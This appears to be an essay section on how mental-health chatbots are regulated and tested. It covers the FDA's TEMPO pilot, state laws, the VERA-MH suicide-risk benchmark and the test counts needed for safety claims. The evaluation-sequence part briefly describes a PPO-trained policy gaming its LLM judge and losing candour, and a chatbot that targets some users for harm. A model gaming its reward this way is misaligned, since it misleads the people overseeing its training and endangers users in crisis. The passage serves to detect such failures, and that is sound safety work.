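The FDA has begun a pilot called TEMPO, which gives some companies earlier access to patients. The agency may waive premarket authorisation while a company collects and shares data from real use. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that the devices must pose no serious risk and that clinicians must supervise their use. Taking part does not guarantee later approval.

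Two of the first four companies in the FDA's digital device pilot work on mental health. SonderMind is developing an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who also receive therapy or medication (Becker's Behavioral Health, *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*). Limbic's product, Unpacked, uses an AI voice agent to deliver 20-minute CBT sessions by phone to Medicare patients, with clinician oversight (Fierce Healthcare, *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). Under the pilot, Unpacked can treat patients with the FDA's knowledge but without its authorisation. The consultancy Innolitics says in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that Unpacked is apparently the first generative device to do substantial clinical work on these terms. Limbic published a randomised, double-blind evaluation of its therapy agents in March 2026, but the evidence that the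 FDA reviewed is not public.

The best argument for earlier access is that people already discuss suicidal thoughts with chatbots that no clinician supervises. If a supervised product is delayed, many of them will keep using the unsupervised chatbots rather than wait. Real use can also reveal problems that a simulation misses.

Critics of early release can reply that data from real use often lack a comparison group. People on Therabot's waiting list improved too, so falling depression scores in a pilot would not prove that the chatbot worked. A user who stops replying after a bad answer may leave no record of harm. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

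Supervised pilots seem justified if a clinician can intervene quickly and the sponsor publishes failures as well as the average benefit. Like the Therabot trial, these pilots are weak evidence about unsupervised use.

### State laws and the British approach

Some American states have gone further than the FDA. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, and for tasks such as keeping records if they review the output, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000.

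Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, from the same year, bars companies from representing that an AI system can provide mental health care. It also bars them from offering a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. That wording applies more readily to a purpose-built therapy chatbot than to a general assistant that gives similar replies.

California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the protocol. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count leaves out crises the chatbot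 missed, and an operator could raise it by sending a hotline number to every user who seems sad.

The United Kingdom's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Like the FDA, the MHRA starts from the product's intended purpose, but it also considers how much the software does. An app that displays fixed text about anxiety is less likely to count as a device than one that analyses a user's answers and adapts treatment to them.

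### VERA-MH, an open test for suicide risk

None of these laws specifies a test that a chatbot must pass. One candidate is VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health. One language model plays the users and another judges the conversations (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*).

The simulated users follow 100 profiles: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. They also differ in age, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and how openly they disclose those thoughts. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per profile, each up to 30 turns long.

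The judge then answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about five aspects of the conversation:

| Aspect | Example of a serious failure |
|---|---|
| Detecting possible risk | Passes over a hint of suicidal thoughts |
| Confirming the risk | Never asks clearly about suicide or safety |
| Guiding the user to human care | Gives no crisis resources when the user needs them |
| Holding a supportive conversation | Shames the user, or validates in a way that may cause harm |
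| Respecting the limits of AI | Encourages the user to rely on it instead of people |

The worst failure found determines the rating for each aspect, so a kind tone can't make up for failing to ask a necessary question. A chatbot also gets a lower rating for raising the alarm when there is no sign of danger.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version against clinicians' ratings. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations between simulated users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77. When GPT-4o was the judge, its agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

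This is far better than the agreement among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, probably in part because narrow questions leave less room for judgement than a five-point grade. However, the clinicians all worked for Spring Health and had practised with the rubric together. Their agreement shows that trained raters can apply it consistently, but clinicians who approach suicide risk differently might still reject some of its rules.

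Even these raters sometimes disagreed completely. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four judge models tested identified only 77–85% of the ratings that the clinicians placed by consensus in the most harmful category.

The simulated users were also imperfect. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. The users' openness about their thoughts matched the instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. This mismatch is a serious weakness because the test needs enough indirect disclosures, which are the hardest to recognise.

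Most of the failures were omissions. In half of the 90 conversations, the GPT-4o judge found that the chatbot had not confirmed whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The judge found information about possible suicide methods in only two. A filter for dangerous text would therefore have missed most of these failures. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes separate research that also found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

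Spring Health reports that its AI scored 82 out of 100, higher than general-purpose chatbots. The company helped write the test and used its results to improve the AI, so this is weak evidence of how the AI would do on unfamiliar cases. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can train a chatbot on the published profiles. A single score also doesn't show whether the AI lost points for clumsy wording or for failing to respond to an immediate danger.

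VERA-MH tests the text of a model's replies, without the pop-ups or human reviewers that a finished app may have. Transluce, an independent research group, used access from three developers to study such differences between models and apps. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations about suicide, psychosis and mania with 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but some still struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

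Safety tests also need to cover more than suicide. In September 2026, Spring Health (2026) invited comments on extending VERA-MH to harm from other people. Two days earlier, OpenAI had released a benchmark built with more than 80 clinicians that covers ordinary conversations as well as emergencies (OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026)).

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a chatbot mishandles a crisis with probability p, and a developer runs n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

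p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Google DeepMind tested its intake chatbot on 256 difficult cases. Even if the chatbot had passed all of them, its true failure rate on such cases could have been about 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. By OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, a chatbot with a million weekly users might have 1,500 who are at risk of suicide. If it failed one in 1,000 of those people, it would still fail one or two of them every week.

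A good chatbot can easily fail such a strict test. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. A developer could allow one failure, but would then need about 4,700 tests to support the same claim. The developer must choose the number of tests and allowed failures in advance, because adding tests after each failure until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

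The formula also holds only if the tests are independent. VERA-MH has 90 profiles with some suicide risk and holds two conversations with each. If the second conversation with a profile always ended like the first, the 180 conversations would give the developer no more information than 90. Thousands of paraphrases of the same few cases would add even less.

Judges' mistakes again raise the number of tests needed. If a judge catches 80% of failures, ruling out a true failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,750 tests in which the judge finds no failures, instead of 3,000. Realistic cases matter too, because no number of tests with open disclosures can show how the chatbot handles a hint.

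### An evaluation sequence for a PPO-trained chatbot

Safety work should begin with an audit of the preference data, before PPO. Clinicians would review the crisis comparisons, choosing the better reply and also labelling each one adequate or inadequate. The labels would catch pairs in which neither reply asks a necessary question, and the developer could then add a reply that does. The developer should also measure the preference model's accuracy on crises separately, because its overall accuracy can hide failures on them. Some of the audited messages should be false alarms, so that the reward doesn't favour including a hotline number in every reply.

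During training, the developer should save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and run the same independent tests on each. If the reward rises while crisis handling or candour gets worse, the policy is over-optimised and an earlier checkpoint is better. An 80% chance of detecting an increase in failures from 5% to 10% requires about 435 conversations per checkpoint. One run of VERA-MH has only 200, but it costs about $220, which is cheap enough to repeat.

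The more checkpoints a developer tests, the more likely it is that a poor one passes by luck. A checkpoint that fails 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing all 256 tests in a set. If the developer tries ten equally poor checkpoints and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 55%. The final test therefore needs cases that the developer did not use to choose the checkpoint.

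Those cases should include conversations far longer than VERA-MH's 30 turns. The developer could place the same disclosure after five, 50 and 300 messages to see whether the safeguards weaken. Testers should also keep the user's message fixed and change only the notes about the user, such as whether they depend on the chatbot. They should then report the worst result for any group, because a chatbot that targets a few users for harm can still have a good average. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 for dependent users, the developer needs about 3,000 tests with those users, regardless of how many tests it has run with other users.

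Clinicians should then compare replies from the chosen checkpoint and the starting model without knowing which model wrote each one. They can catch a policy that has learned to score higher with its LLM judge without giving better replies, as well as replies that meet the rubric but would alienate a patient. Some of the clinicians should have had no part in writing the rubric. If one clinician rates a reply as good practice and another rates it as seriously dangerous, the developer needs to find out why before averaging their scores.

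The next step is a supervised, randomised trial comparing the PPO-trained version with the starting model, because none of the earlier steps can establish whether the higher reward benefited patients. Staff should supervise the conversations as closely as in the Therabot trial and record each intervention as a possible failure of the chatbot, even when the patient is not harmed. Follow-up questionnaires could detect dependence.

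Release should then proceed in stages, because the rarest failures will appear only among many users. The first stages may include very few crises. At OpenAI's rate for ChatGPT, 1,000 users would include one or two people at risk of suicide each week. A therapy app would probably have more, since its users are more likely to be ill.

The developer should write the stopping rules before the first stage of the rollout. For example, a rule might halt the rollout if reviewers confirm four mishandled crises in the first 1,000. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, this rule would stop the release by mistake only about 2% of the time, and at five in 1,000 it would stop the release about 73% of the time. Some failures, such as giving a suicidal person instructions for self-harm, should stop the release after a single case. Reviewers also have to sample conversations the crisis classifier did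 not flag, or the count will leave out every crisis the classifier missed.

A new round of PPO produces a different policy, so the earlier results no longer apply. Developers can agree on some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. For a therapy chatbot, the plan could list the tests that each retrained version must pass and the changes that would require a new trial. Changing the reward should require a new trial, even if the developer expects users to notice only a slightly warmer tone.
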